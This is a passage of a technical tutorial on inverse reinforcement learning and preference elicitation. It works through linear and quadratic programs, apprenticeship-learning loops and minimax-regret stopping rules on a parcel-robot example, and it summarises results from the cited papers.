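and their sum is −2R₁ − 1.8R₂ + 3.8R₃. With R_max = 1 and no penalty, the best reward is (−1, −1, 1), which punishes the robot everywhere except in the right-hand room. Once λ passes 1.8, a nonzero reward in the middle room costs more than it adds, so the program returns (−1, 0, 1). Above 2, it returns (0, 0, 1), which rewards only the destination. Above 3.8, even that costs too much and the program returns zero, the solution it was supposed to avoid.

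Every problem has such a threshold. According to Fischer's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2012), Ng and Russell suggest setting λ just below it, which gives the simplest reward that isn't zero everywhere. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker, 2025) derives a formula for the threshold but notes that people usually find it by repeatedly halving an interval. The choice of R_max hardly matters, because it changes only the scale of the result.

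Zhu and colleagues ran the program on a 16-by-16 grid with five actions, including staying put, and a 10% chance that a move went astray. The run took 1.65 seconds. The cosine of the angle between the recovered and true rewards was 0.85, where 1 would mean the same direction. The best policy for the recovered reward took the expert's action in 94% of states. The constraints require the expert's action to be at least as good as any other in every state, so the remaining 6% must be ties, or differences too small for the solver to resolve. The constraints allow ties even in states where the expert preferred one action.

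*On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) removes the ties by requiring each gap to be at least some positive number b. Komanduru and Honorio similarly require Fₐᵢ·R ≥ 1 and look for the reward with the smallest sum of absolute values. They can use 1 as the bound because the scale of the reward is arbitrary, so any reward with strictly positive gaps can be scaled up until every gap is at least 1.

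They tested this in cases where the learner had to estimate the transition probabilities from sampled runs. In 30 random problems with five states and five actions, and 30 with seven of each, they checked whether the expert's policy was still optimal under the learned reward and the true probabilities. With enough samples, their version succeeded in almost every trial and Ng and Russell's program succeeded far less often, probably because a slight error can turn a gap of zero negative, while a gap of 1 can shrink a little and stay positive. The test problems were small and used γ = 0.1, so rewards more than a step or two away had little effect.

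### The program for comparisons

An evaluator's answers compare whole policies, so the learner can work with the feature weights directly. It looks for the weights that satisfy every answer by the widest margin t:

maximise t

subject to w·(μ(A) − μ(B)) ≥ t for every answer "A over B",

with every weight non-negative and the weights summing to 1.

For the robot, this becomes:

maximise t

3w₁ − 4w₂ + w₃ ≥ t

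2w₁ + w₂ − 6w₃ ≥ t

−2w₁ + 3w₂ + w₃ ≥ t

w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 1, and w₁, w₂, w₃ ≥ 0

The variables are the three weights and t. The solver must allow t to be negative, because a negative result means that no permitted weights satisfy all the answers.

This program is small enough to solve by hand. If all three answers hold by exactly t, the left sides of their constraints are equal. Equating those for A over B and D over A gives 5w₁ = 7w₂, and equating those for B over C and D over A gives 4w₁ = 2w₂ + 7w₃. Since the weights sum to 1, they are 49/102, 35/102 and 18/102, or about (0.480, 0.343, 0.176). The margin t is 25/102, or about 0.245.

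No other weights give a larger t. The difference vectors for A over B, B over C and D over A, multiplied by 37/102, 11/102 and 54/102, add up to (25/102, 25/102, 25/102). The multipliers sum to 1, so the same combination of the three left sides is a weighted average, and it equals 25/102 for any weights that sum to 1. The smallest left side can't be larger than this average, so t can't exceed 25/102.

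Our learner maximises the smallest margin, while Ng and Russell came closer to maximising the total. One of their other programs compares the expert with a list of rival policies and, as Fischer describes it, adds up the differences in value, counting negative ones double. If our learner maximised the total of the three left sides while keeping each at least zero, it would choose the weights (0.6, 0.4, 0). The total would be 1.8, compared with 0.735 for the weights above, but B over C would account for 1.6 of it, and D and A would tie even though the evaluator preferred D.

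A margin also protects the learner from errors in the feature expectations, which are often estimated from simulated runs. When the weights are non-negative and sum to 1, an error of at most e in each entry of a difference vector changes the left side by at most e. The learned weights therefore satisfy the true constraints as long as no entry is off by more than 0.245.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) uses a program of the same form to design a reward for a given task. The designer lists the acceptable policies, and the program finds a reward that makes them equally valuable while maximising ε, the margin by which they beat every policy that differs from one of them in a single action. If the best ε isn't positive, the algorithm reports that no suitable reward function exists. The paper also proves that similar programs work for rankings of policies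 and of trajectories.

This failure can happen even when the reward can take any value in any state. In one example with two states and two actions, the agent should use each action in exactly one state. Any reward that makes both ways of doing this optimal also makes it optimal to use the same action in both states. So when the comparison program fails, the evaluator may have made a mistake, or the preferences may be sensible but impossible to express with a reward of the assumed form.

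*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) considers comparisons that come with a minimum margin. If D beats A by at least 0.1, the learner can require w·(μ(D) − μ(A)) ≥ 0.1, which rules out w = 0 without normalisation. Margins add up along a chain, so if A also beats B by at least 0.5 and B beats C by at least 0.1, then D beats C by at least 0.7. The drawback is that someone has to supply the margins.

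### A limit on Euclidean length

Abbeel and Ng also maximised a margin t, in their case between an expert and the policies the learner had already found. They required the Euclidean length of w to be at most 1. With three features, the limit is

w₁² + w₂² + w₃² ≤ 1.

A linear program can't include this constraint because it squares the weights. The permitted weights form a ball, which has no flat sides or corners, so the best point can lie anywhere on its surface.

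A change of variables turns the problem into a standard quadratic program, which has a quadratic objective and linear constraints. Suppose some weights achieve a positive margin, and let u = w/t. Each constraint w·d ≥ t, where d is a difference vector, becomes u·d ≥ 1. At the best solution w has length 1, since otherwise we could stretch it and increase the margin, so u has length 1/t. The largest margin therefore corresponds to the shortest u:

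minimise u₁² + u₂² + u₃² subject to u·d ≥ 1 for every answer.

A support vector machine solves the same problem. It is a classifier that separates two groups of labelled points with the flat boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. Abbeel and Ng gave the expert's feature expectations one label and those of all other policies the opposite label, and noted that ordinary support vector software could then find the weights. For comparisons, the points are the difference vectors, which must all lie on the same side of a plane through the origin.

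Quadratic programs of this kind are convex and standard software solves them reliably, so the choice between the two forms is mostly about which weights they pick. The table gives the results for the robot after the first answer alone and after all three:

| Limit on the weights | After A over B only | After all three answers |
|---|---|---|
| Non-negative, sum to 1 | (1, 0, 0) | (0.480, 0.343, 0.176) |
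| Each between −1 and 1 | (1, −1, 1) | (1, 0.714, 0.367) |
| Euclidean length at most 1 | (0.588, −0.784, 0.196) | (0.780, 0.557, 0.286) |

After one answer, the weights depend more on the limit than on the evidence. Each linear program has its solution at a corner of the permitted region, so the first puts all the weight on speed and the second gives every feature the largest weight allowed. The Euclidean limit produces the difference vector scaled to length 1. The weights also depend on the units. If the designer had measured battery in units a quarter of the size, A's advantage in battery would have been 4 instead of 1, and the first program would have put all the weight on battery.

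After three answers, the three weight vectors have different sizes but point in the same direction, because within each solution all three answers hold by the same margin. With three features, that is enough to fix the direction. Other answers could give vectors that point in different directions. The margins are 0.245, 0.510 and 0.398, but they are on different scales, so the largest doesn't indicate a better fit.

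The learner can also rescale the difference vectors, and *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) divides each one by its length. This leaves every half-space unchanged but affects which point inside the cone has the largest margin. Two very different policies can have a long difference vector, which lets w reach a given margin even at a small angle to the boundary plane. Dividing by length removes this effect, so if w has length 1, the program finds the direction with the largest angle to its nearest plane. For the robot, that direction is (0.494, 0.342, 0.164) after rescaling to a sum of 1, only slightly different from the result with the original vectors.

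### Comparing the result with the true weights

The program's estimate of (0.480, 0.343, 0.176) is close to the true weights of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), at an angle of about 5 degrees. This was partly luck, because an evaluator with weights of (0.58, 0.41, 0.01) would have given the same three answers. The program would then have returned the same estimate, with a battery weight of 0.176 when the true one was 0.01. Da Silva and colleagues reported the average of the corners of the consistent region, which for our robot would be (0.528, 0.367, 0.105). This average fits the answers equally well.

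| Policy | Value under true weights | Value under learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| D | 5.50 | 5.48 |
| A | 5.40 | 5.24 |
| B | 4.90 | 4.99 |
| C | 4.80 | 4.75 |

The learned weights rank the four policies correctly, but so would any weights with a positive margin, because the three answers already put D above A, A above B and B above C.

The sizes of the gaps are less accurate. The true gaps are 0.1 between D and A, 0.5 between A and B, and 0.1 between B and C, but the learned weights make every gap 0.245. The evaluator never said how much better one policy was than another, and the gaps are equal because the program raised the smallest one until all three were the same. This can lead to mistakes on new choices. If the robot could gain one unit of speed by giving up 1.5 units of quiet, the evaluator would accept the exchange, since it is worth 0.5 − 0.45 = 0.05. Under the learned weights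 it is worth about −0.03, so the robot would turn it down.

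## Running the loop with an evaluator, and with an expert's demonstrations

The parcel robot's learner had three answers, but it would normally have to choose its own questions. One way is to find several weight vectors that fit the answers so far, work out the best policy for each, and ask the evaluator about those policies. The learner can run a similar loop with an expert's demonstrations instead of questions, because it assumes that the expert is better than every policy it has found.

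### Asking an evaluator

Da Silva and colleagues start with all the weights that are non-negative and sum to 1. Their algorithm then repeats these steps:

1. List the corners of the set of consistent weights.
2. Find the best policy for the weights at each corner, and its feature expectations.
3. For every pair of corners, ask the evaluator which of the two policies is better, or whether they are equally good.
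4. Turn each answer into a constraint, and discard those that the existing constraints already imply.
5. If none are left, stop. Otherwise, add one of them and return to step 1.

Each round solves a linear feasibility problem, which has constraints but no objective. (In step 4, the paper actually keeps a constraint if it is "linearly independent" of the others. No constraint could pass that test if we took it literally, because the requirements that each weight be non-negative already span every direction.)

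At the start, each corner puts all the weight on one feature. The parcel robot's best policy is A for speed, B for quiet and C for battery, so the learner asks about those three. The evaluator prefers A to B, A to C, and B to C. Suppose the learner adds the constraint for A over B. The set of consistent weights now has corners at (1, 0, 0), (0.571, 0.429, 0), (0, 0.2, 0.8) and (0, 0, 1), where the best policies are A, D, C and C. D has not come up before, and the evaluator prefers it to both A and C. Once the learner has added those two constraints, one per round, the corners are

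(0.6, 0.4, 0), (0.571, 0.429, 0), (0.462, 0.192, 0.346) and (0.372, 0.349, 0.279).

D is the best policy at all four corners, although it ties with A, C or both at three of them. If the learner settles ties in favour of D, it has no more questions to ask. It has asked five different ones, and the average of the corners is (0.501, 0.342, 0.156), close to the true weights of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). It never used the answers for A over C and B over C, because the algorithm adds only one constraint per round and drops the rest. Those answers would have narrowed the weights further, but the learner didn't need them to find D.

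Da Silva and colleagues prove that the loop ends with the right policy if some non-negative weights reproduce all of the evaluator's preferences. Suppose the loop has stopped, and D is the evaluator's favourite among the policies found at the corners. If the learner found a different policy, A, at some corner, D is worth at least as much as A there, because the constraint for D over A holds throughout the set. But A is the best policy at that corner, so the two tie. D is therefore a best policy at every corner. All the other weights in the set are averages of the corners, so D is best for every choice of weights in the set, including the true weights.

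Because of the ties, a learner using exactly (0.6, 0.4, 0) could still choose A. Using the average of the corners avoids this, because D is strictly better than A at that point.

The theorem doesn't limit the number of questions. The loop must end, because there are finitely many policies with one fixed action per state and the learner never adds the same constraint twice. But the first round alone can take 66 questions with 12 features, and later rounds may have more corners. Later methods choose pairs more selectively.

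### The rescue robots

Da Silva and colleagues tested the algorithm on three simulated robots that had to take victims out of a building. The Crawler could use stairs but could only push doors open. The Puller could push and pull doors but couldn't use stairs, and the Walker could do neither. The evaluator used one of two objectives, each with its own weights for walking, doors and stairs. Some doors were worth going through under objective 1 but not under objective 2.

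| | Objective 1 | Questions | Objective 2 | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True weights | (−0.10, −0.15, −0.75) | | (−0.10, −0.30, −0.60) | |
| Walker | (−0.338, −0.333, −0.329) | 3 | (−0.338, −0.333, −0.329) | 3 |
| Puller | (−0.242, −0.375, −0.383) | 28 | (−0.180, −0.507, −0.313) | 15 |
| Crawler | (−0.162, −0.262, −0.576) | 15 | (−0.127, −0.477, −0.396) | 10 |

Every robot ended with its own best policy, even though some of the learned weights are far from the true ones. The stair weight is especially inaccurate. From most rooms, every way out of the building involves stairs, so changing this weight doesn't change the best policy, and the loop can find that policy without estimating the weight accurately.

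This becomes a problem when a designer wants to use the weights elsewhere. Da Silva and colleagues gave each robot the weights that the other two had learned for each of the two objectives. The robot still found its best policy in seven of the 12 combinations. Four of the five failures used the Walker's weights, and the worst of these left the Crawler with a value of −0.793 when −0.681 was possible. The remaining failure, the Puller using the Crawler's weights for objective 2, reduced the value by less than 1%. Three questions were enough for the Walker because it had few choices, but finding the best policy for a robot with more choices required more information about the weights.

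In these tests, the evaluator and the robot used the same exact numbers. *Extração de preferências sobre comportamentos observados* ("Eliciting preferences over observed behaviours"), by Da Silva, Lima and Costa, instead considers a person who watches the behaviour. Their example is a self-driving car that takes someone to work. The passenger could compare two whole weeks of commuting, and a preference for one week would mean its trips had a higher total utility. A week gives a fairer picture of a policy than a single trip, which might happen to meet no traffic. If the passenger and the car measure the same things separately and with some error, their measurements agree only on average, so the car needs repeated observations. If they pay attention to different things, the car has no direct way to relate the answers to its own measurements. Da Silva developed constraints for this case in a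 2009 doctoral thesis, *Preference elicitation using evaluation over observed behaviours*.

### Assuming that the expert is better

Abbeel and Ng replaced the evaluator's answers with an assumption. Their learner records an expert, estimates the expert's feature expectations μ(E), and starts a list of policies with any policy at all. It then repeats these steps:

1. Find the weights w, with Euclidean length at most 1, that give the largest margin t for which w·μ(E) ≥ w·μ(π) + t for every policy π on the list.
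2. If t ≤ ε, where ε is a tolerance that the designer has chosen, stop.
3. Otherwise, find the best policy for w, add it to the list, and return to step 1.

Suppose the expert demonstrates D and the list starts with A. The weights that best separate D from A point along the difference vector (−2, 3, 1), with a margin of 3.74. These weights penalise speed, and the best policy for them is C. After C is added to the list, the weights become (0.016, 0.865, −0.502), the margin falls to 2.06, and the best policy is B. After B is added, the weights become (0.710, 0.617, 0.339), the margin falls to 0.77, and the best policy is D. The learner has now matched the expert, so the next margin is zero and the loop stops.

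It found D without asking anybody a question. The last weights, rescaled to sum to 1, are (0.426, 0.370, 0.204), which is fairly close to the true weights. But the demonstration showed only that D was best, and these weights give A, B and C exactly the same value, 4.96, whereas the evaluator preferred A to B and B to C.

Often no single policy matches the expert. The learner then looks for the mixture of policies on its list that comes closest to μ(E), and this mixture is at most ε away when the loop stops. Abbeel and Ng assume that the absolute values of the true weights sum to at most 1, so the length of w* is also at most 1. The mixture's value therefore differs from the expert's by

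|w*·μ(mixture) − w*·μ(E)| ≤ (length of w*) × (distance between the two) ≤ ε.

This holds for any true weights of that size, so the learner doesn't have to recover them. Alternatively, the designer can look through the policies on the list and pick one. The list contains at least one policy whose value is no lower than the expert's minus ε, and the designer needs to examine at most k + 1 policies.

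### How long the expert's loop takes

Abbeel and Ng prove that their loop stops after at most

O( k/((1−γ)²ε²) · log( k/((1−γ)ε) ) )

iterations, where O( ) leaves out a constant factor. The margin t is the distance from the expert to the nearest mixture of policies on the list. Feature values lie between 0 and 1, so each feature total is at most 1/(1−γ), and the distance can't start above √k/(1−γ). The new policy goes as far as any policy can in the direction from that mixture towards the expert, so mixing some of it in brings the learner closer. As long as the distance is more than ε, each iteration multiplies it by at most

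√k / √(k + (1−γ)²ε²).

This is barely less than 1. With three features, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, guaranteeing the result would take about 309,000 iterations. In practice the loop is much faster, and Abbeel and Ng ran 30 iterations in each of their driving tests.

A simpler version, the projection method, doesn't need a quadratic program. It moves to the point nearest the expert on the line from the current mixture to the newest policy. The next weights are the vector from that point to the expert. The projection method has the same bound and converged slightly faster in the tests.

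Abbeel and Ng tested their learner on a grid of 128 by 128 squares in which 30% of moves went astray. They divided the grid into 64 regions, gave each region its own feature, and placed rewards in about one region in ten. The expert followed the optimal policy. With only a few demonstrations, the learner performed almost as well as the expert. A learner that copied the expert's actions in familiar squares and moved at random elsewhere needed far more demonstrations, probably because it had to see what the expert did in each of 16,384 squares, while Abbeel and Ng's learner only had to estimate 64 totals.

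In the driving tests, one of the researchers demonstrated five styles for two minutes each, including hitting as many cars as possible. The learner reproduced all five. For the crashing style, the collision feature averaged 0.117 for the demonstrator and 0.133 for the learner.

### A single linear program

Matching the expert has a drawback. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, point out that such a learner does almost as well as the expert but also almost as badly. They assume, as da Silva and colleagues do, that the designer knows which features are good, so the weights are non-negative and sum to 1. The learner then looks for the policy with the largest guaranteed advantage over the expert:

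maximise over π the smallest of μᵢ(π) − μᵢ(E), over all features i.

The worst case is the feature with the smallest difference, because all the true weight might be on that feature. Copying the expert gives a difference of zero on every feature, so the best guaranteed advantage is never negative.

Suppose the parcel robot's expert follows A on half of all trips and B on the other half. The expert's feature expectations are (6.5, 4, 3.5), which are worth 5.15 under the true weights. Starting from A, Abbeel and Ng's loop would find B next and stop with a half-and-half mixture, also worth 5.15. But following A on 30% of trips and D on 70% gives (6.6, 4.1, 4.7), which beats the expert by at least 0.1 on every feature. This mixture is worth 5.47, close to the 5.5 of D alone.

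Syed and Schapire tried both methods on a simulated driver who went slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road. Abbeel and Ng's projection method copied the driver's 2.23 collisions per second. Syed and Schapire's algorithm drove at medium speed, stayed on the road and hit nothing. It drove the same way with no expert, so the improvement seems to have come from knowing which features were good rather than from the demonstration. A designer who is unsure about a feature can include both it and its negative. If the designer does this for every feature, no policy can have a guaranteed advantage, and the learner goes back to imitating the expert.

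Syed and Schapire still used a loop. Syed and colleagues replaced it with one linear program, using the visit counts x(s, a) as variables:

maximise B

subject to Σ φᵢ(s, a)·x(s, a) − μᵢ(E) ≥ B for every feature i,

and to the flow equations, with no x(s, a) below zero.

The constraints on the features make B the guaranteed advantage. The learner gets its policy directly from the visit counts in the solution, without using reward weights.

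Syed and colleagues measured how long each method took to find a policy with at least 95% of the value of the expert's. On a 48-by-48 grid with 2,304 features, the linear program took 11 seconds, compared with 1,402 seconds for the fastest version of the earlier algorithm that solved the MDP by standard iterative methods. The advantage was smaller on a 256-by-256 grid with 64 features, where the times were 589 and 1,470 seconds. They didn't time Abbeel and Ng's algorithm.

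The linear program did worse than the loop when the expert was poor. In one test, the expert drove as fast as possible but ignored collisions and the edge of the road. Averaged over 10,000 random sets of true weights, the expert's policy was worth 8.25, the linear program's 8.84 and the loop's 9.83. No policy could drive faster than this expert, so the guaranteed advantage was zero. The linear program therefore gave the same score to every policy that matched the expert's speed and was no worse on the other features, even if some were much better on those features.

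### Going beyond the expert

Both kinds of loop need a simulator and a way to find the best policy for given weights. The expert's loop needs no human effort after the recording, while an evaluator has to answer new questions in each round. If someone can drive well, two minutes of driving takes little effort compared with 28 careful comparisons.

In Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Paul Christiano, first author on the study in which a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, describes the weights in the expert's loop as a classifier that distinguishes the expert from every policy found so far. The learner, meanwhile, searches for a policy that the classifier will misidentify as the expert. Christiano therefore sees Abbeel and Ng's method as a form of imitation, and concludes that it can never outperform the expert and will reproduce every quirk that a linear function of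 the features can detect.

It can also do much worse when the learner is less capable than the expert in some way. In Christiano's example, a person playing a video game sometimes collects a star, which the learner can't do. The classifier may come to rely on the star. The learner may then pursue stars and score very few points, even though it could have matched the person's score. Christiano suggests that the person inspect the classifier and stop collecting stars.

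His conclusion about performance is right for the mixture that matches the expert. If the expert always follows A and the list starts with B, the learner finds A and stops without considering D. But the conclusion doesn't apply when the designer acts as an evaluator by picking a policy from the list. With the expert who alternates between A and B, the list contains both, and a designer who picks A gets 5.4 instead of 5.15.

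The limit doesn't apply to da Silva and colleagues' loop either, because the method never uses the evaluator's own performance. Suppose the evaluator can operate the robot only well enough to follow A. The learner still finds D by working out the best policy for one of its corners, and the evaluator only has to recognise that D is better than A.

Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, studied when a learner can outperform its demonstrator. They prove that a complete ranking of the policies never leaves a larger set of possible weights than knowing only which policy is best. The three-way tie between A, B and C shows what a ranking can add. They also prove that the learner is certain to beat the demonstrator if

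(best possible value) − (demonstrator's value) > e + 2r/(1−γ),

where e is the largest difference in any feature total between the learner's policy and the best one, and r is the largest error in the learned reward for any state. It is therefore easier to guarantee an improvement on a bad demonstrator than on a good one. With γ = 0.9, even a reward error of 0.01 makes the right-hand side at least 0.2. An expert who follows A is only 0.1 below the best, so the theorem couldn't guarantee an improvement, although one might still happen.

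*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019), an earlier paper from the same group, introduced a method that learned from demonstrations already ranked from worst to best and outperformed the demonstrators on Atari games. Brown and colleagues then produced the rankings automatically. They trained a copy of the demonstrator, added more and more random actions, and assumed that the noisier versions were worse. A neural network learned a reward from these rankings, and policies trained on that reward beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, so comparisons among mediocre behaviours were often enough to find a better one. In Breakout, the average score was 94.7, compared with 59 for the best demonstration. These figures come from the best of three training runs for each task, and the very large gain in another game, Q*bert,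 came from a known loophole.

A learner can also do better than its demonstrators if it doesn't try to match them. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, the designer states how far each demonstrator might fall short of the best policy. The learner then keeps only the rewards under which no policy beats that demonstrator by more than the stated amount. One test used a grid with 20 shortcuts, and each demonstrator knew just one of them. Under the learned reward, the truly optimal policy fell short of the best possible by 0.389 with one demonstrator and by 0.043 with 20, where zero would be perfect. With a standard method that fitted one reward to all the demonstrations, the shortfall stayed at about 0.55. If the designer doesn't know how bad each demonstrator is, the paper suggests starting with loose limits and tightening them gradually.

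An evaluator doesn't need to perform the task well, but the method depends on their judgement. If the evaluator can't tell D from A and calls them equally good, the learner adds the constraint −2w₁ + 3w₂ + w₃ = 0. The two policies then have the same value under all the remaining weights, so the learner may settle on A. The robot's loss would be only 0.1 here, but it could be much greater if the evaluator overlooked a more important difference.

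## Deciding when enough has been asked

The parcel robot's learner has three answers: A beats B, B beats C, and D beats A. The weights that fit all three cover about 2.6% of the triangle of non-negative weights that sum to 1. The battery weight could still be anything from 0 to 0.22 in that region, so a designer who wanted to know how much the evaluator cares about battery would have to keep asking. But the learner can stop if it only has to choose among these four policies, because D is worth at least as much as A, B and C at every corner of the region, and therefore everywhere in it.

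### Three sets that are easy to confuse

The consistent weights are the weight vectors that satisfy every answer so far. Each has at least one best policy, and a policy is a candidate if it is best for at least one consistent weight vector. The expert is whoever would act optimally under the true weights, even if the learner never sees that person act. The feasible reward set of the expert's policy contains all the weights under which that policy is optimal. For the robot with four policies, the expert's policy is D.

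| Set | Members | For the robot after three answers |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent weights | Weight vectors | 2.6% of the triangle |
| Candidates | Policies | D, and A where it ties with D |
| Feasible reward set of D | Weight vectors | 11.9% of the triangle |

New answers can shrink the sets of consistent weights and candidates, but they don't affect the feasible reward set, which depends only on the expert's policy and the alternatives to it.

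Truthful answers never exclude the true weights w*, because w* satisfies every constraint that the learner derives from those answers. The expert's policy is optimal under w*, so it is a candidate before the first question and after every answer. The learner therefore can't use that policy's presence among the candidates to decide that it has asked enough.

The answers rule out alternatives to the expert's policy. All four of the robot's policies are candidates at first, since each is best for some weights. The answer "A over B" removes B, because either A or D is now better than B for every consistent weight vector. "B over C" removes C in the same way. "D over A" leaves A as a candidate only along one edge of the set of consistent weight vectors, where it ties with D.

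The questions can stop once every weight vector consistent with the answers lies in the feasible reward set of the expert's policy, which is the set of weights that make that policy optimal. The robot's 2.6% lies entirely inside D's 11.9%.

If an engineer fits a stronger motor, the robot gains a fifth policy, E, with feature expectations (7, 5, 2). The consistent weights stay the same, because no answer involved E. But D's feasible reward set shrinks to 6.9% of the triangle and no longer contains all the consistent weights. E gains one unit of speed over D and loses three of battery, so it is better whenever the speed weight is more than three times the battery weight, which is true for about 70% of the consistent set. D is still better under the true weights, by 5.5 to 5.4, but the learner's data can't establish that.

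### Maximum and minimax regret

A learner that doesn't know the expert's policy can't check directly whether the consistent weights lie inside its feasible reward set. It can instead take a policy that it might use and work out how much that policy could lose. The regret of a policy π under weights w is the amount by which it falls short of the best policy for those weights:

regret(π, w) = max over π′ of w·μ(π′) − w·μ(π)

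The maximum regret of π is its largest regret over all the weights consistent with the answers. Minimax regret is the smallest maximum regret that any policy can achieve. If a policy's maximum regret is 0.1, no other policy can beat it by more than 0.1 under the true weights, provided the answers were truthful. A designer can choose a tolerance and stop asking questions once minimax regret falls below it. Abbeel and Ng's rule of stopping when the margin falls below ε gives a similar guarantee, but relative to the expert they recorded.

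For any one rival, the difference in value changes linearly with the weights, so it is largest at a corner of the consistent set. For the robot we only have to check four points:

| Consistent weights | Regret of D | Regret of E | Regret of the best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.4, 0) | 0.600 | 0 | 0.142 |
| (0.571, 0.429, 0) | 0.571 | 0 | 0.135 |
| (0.514, 0.270, 0.216) | 0 | 0.135 | 0.103 |
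| (0.426, 0.370, 0.204) | 0 | 0.185 | 0.142 |

The maximum regret is 0.6 for D and 0.185 for E. A robot that chooses between them at random before each trip, following D 24% of the time and E 76%, has a maximum regret of 0.142, and no other policy or mixture does better.

So the rule favours E, although D is better under the true weights. This happens because maximum regret measures how much a choice could lose and doesn't estimate which policy is best. D could lose 0.6 if the evaluator cares nothing for battery, while E can't lose more than 0.185 under any consistent weights. The guarantee also holds, since the mixture is worth 5.42 under the true weights, a loss of 0.08. A designer who can accept a loss of 0.15 can stop here, but one who can accept only 0.1 needs at least one more answer, and a direct comparison of D and E would be enough.

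The tolerance depends on the scale of the weights, since doubling them doubles every regret. If the weights sum to 1, a regret of 0.1 equals the reward lost when every feature is 0.1 units lower, and the designer can judge whether that loss is acceptable.

Another cautious rule, maximin, picks the policy whose lowest possible value is highest. For the robot this is D, which is worth at least 5.43 under any consistent weights, compared with 5.24 for E. Maximin happens to pick the right policy here, but it uses only each policy's value under the weights where that policy scores worst, even if every other policy would also score badly under them. Regret compares policies under the same weights, so it counts only losses that a different choice could have avoided.

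### Computing the worst case

Checking every corner works for three features but becomes impossible as the number of features grows. If a learner knows only an upper and a lower bound for each of 50 rewards, the set of possible rewards has 2⁵⁰ corners, more than a thousand trillion. A single linear program can't replace the search, because finding the worst case means choosing the weights and the rival policy together, and the rival's value is the product of the two.

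Regan and Boutilier's *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2009) computes minimax regret by alternating between two problems. The master problem is a linear program that finds the policy with the smallest regret against a short list of threats, each of which is a possible reward function together with its best policy. The subproblem searches all possible reward functions for the one under which that policy has the greatest regret. If this regret is greater than the value found in the master problem, the learner adds the new threat to the list and solves the master problem again. Otherwise the policy is optimal, and its maximum regret is the minimax regret.

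On the robot, this takes three rounds:

1. The list is empty, so the learner can begin with any policy, say D. The worst threat to D is E under the weights (0.6, 0.4, 0), with a loss of 0.6.
2. With that threat on the list, the master problem returns E, which has no regret against it. The worst threat to E is D under (0.426, 0.370, 0.204), with a loss of 0.185.
3. With both threats on the list, the master problem returns the mixture of D and E, with a regret of 0.142. The subproblem finds nothing worse, so the computation ends.

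Each master solution gives a lower bound on minimax regret, and each subproblem gives an upper bound. The bounds usually get close early, so a learner that needs only a rough value can stop the computation before they meet.

The subproblem takes the most time to solve. Regan and Boutilier wrote it as a mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. The whole-number variables, one for each state and action, are 1 if the rival policy takes that action in that state and 0 if it doesn't. Exact solutions were practical only for small MDPs. In *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, Regan and Boutilier (2010) credit Xu and Mannor with showing that the whole problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time.

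Letting the 0-or-1 variables take fractional values turns the subproblem into an ordinary linear program, which is much faster to solve. In tests on random MDPs, the resulting error in minimax regret averaged well under 10%. But the approximation can only miss threats, so any error understates the regret. A learner that compared the approximate regret with its tolerance could therefore stop too early.

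### Using only the candidate policies

The worst threat to any policy is always one of the candidates, because an adversary that has picked the weights does most damage with the best policy for those weights. If the learner has a list of the candidates, it can replace the mixed-integer program with one small linear program for each of them:

maximise w·μ(candidate) − w·μ(π) over the consistent weights w.

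The largest answer is the maximum regret of π. On small random problems, this was about ten times faster than the mixed-integer version.

Regan and Boutilier start the list of candidates with the best policy for an arbitrary reward. They change that policy's action in a single state and use a linear program to look for a reward under which the altered policy beats everything on the list. If they find one, they add the best policy for that reward. They repeat this for every state, action and listed policy until no change produces an improvement, and prove that the list is then complete.

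The length of the list depends mostly on the number of unknown reward parameters. When the reward depended on two yes-or-no attributes of the state, which takes four parameters, going from 4 states to 64 raised the average number of candidates only from 3 to 11. With the number of states fixed at 64, adding parameters made the list grow quickly:

| Reward parameters | Candidates, on average | Time to find them |
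|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 second |
| 4 | 10 | 5 seconds |
| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

This favours a reward built from a few features over one with a separate number for every state and action. A partial list of policies can also be enough. Suppose that, for every possible reward, the best policy on the list is within e of the true best. Then the computed minimax regret is at most e too low, and the recommended policy has a maximum regret within 2e of the smallest possible. In problems with 256 states and six parameters, a list of 500 policies brought the average error below 2%.

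*Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs* (Regan and Boutilier, 2011) built this into a complete question loop. Each answer shrinks the set of possible rewards, which rules out some policies on the list. The learner replaces them with candidates it had left out. The loop stops when the computed regret plus the error limit e is below the tolerance, which keeps it from stopping too early.

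### How many questions the rule needs

In their 2009 experiments, Regan and Boutilier used yes-or-no questions about single rewards, such as whether the reward for a certain action in a certain state is at least 5. They noted that an analyst could rephrase such a question as a choice between a sure outcome and a gamble, and that the method would also work with comparisons of policies or trajectories. A program with a known reward answered the questions, so the experiments show how much information the rule needs but not whether people could supply it.

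One experiment used 20 random MDPs, each with 10 states, 5 actions and 50 unknown rewards. A learner that asked about the rewards that mattered most to the policies in its current solution reached a maximum regret of zero after fewer than 100 questions on average. It had found a nearly optimal policy before the 50th question and needed the rest to prove it. By the end, the ranges of possible values for the rewards still had 67.8% of their original total length. A learner that always asked about the reward with the widest range reduced the total length to 15.6%, but its regret fell more slowly because most of what it learned had no bearing on the choice of policy.

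Regan and Boutilier also simulated a system that divides computing resources between two servers, with 900 state-action pairs. Regret was almost zero after 200 questions, which covered only 12% of the pairs. A learner that used maximin to choose its policies and questions covered 68% of the pairs and did worse on every measure. After the early stages, this included the worst-case value that maximin is supposed to improve.

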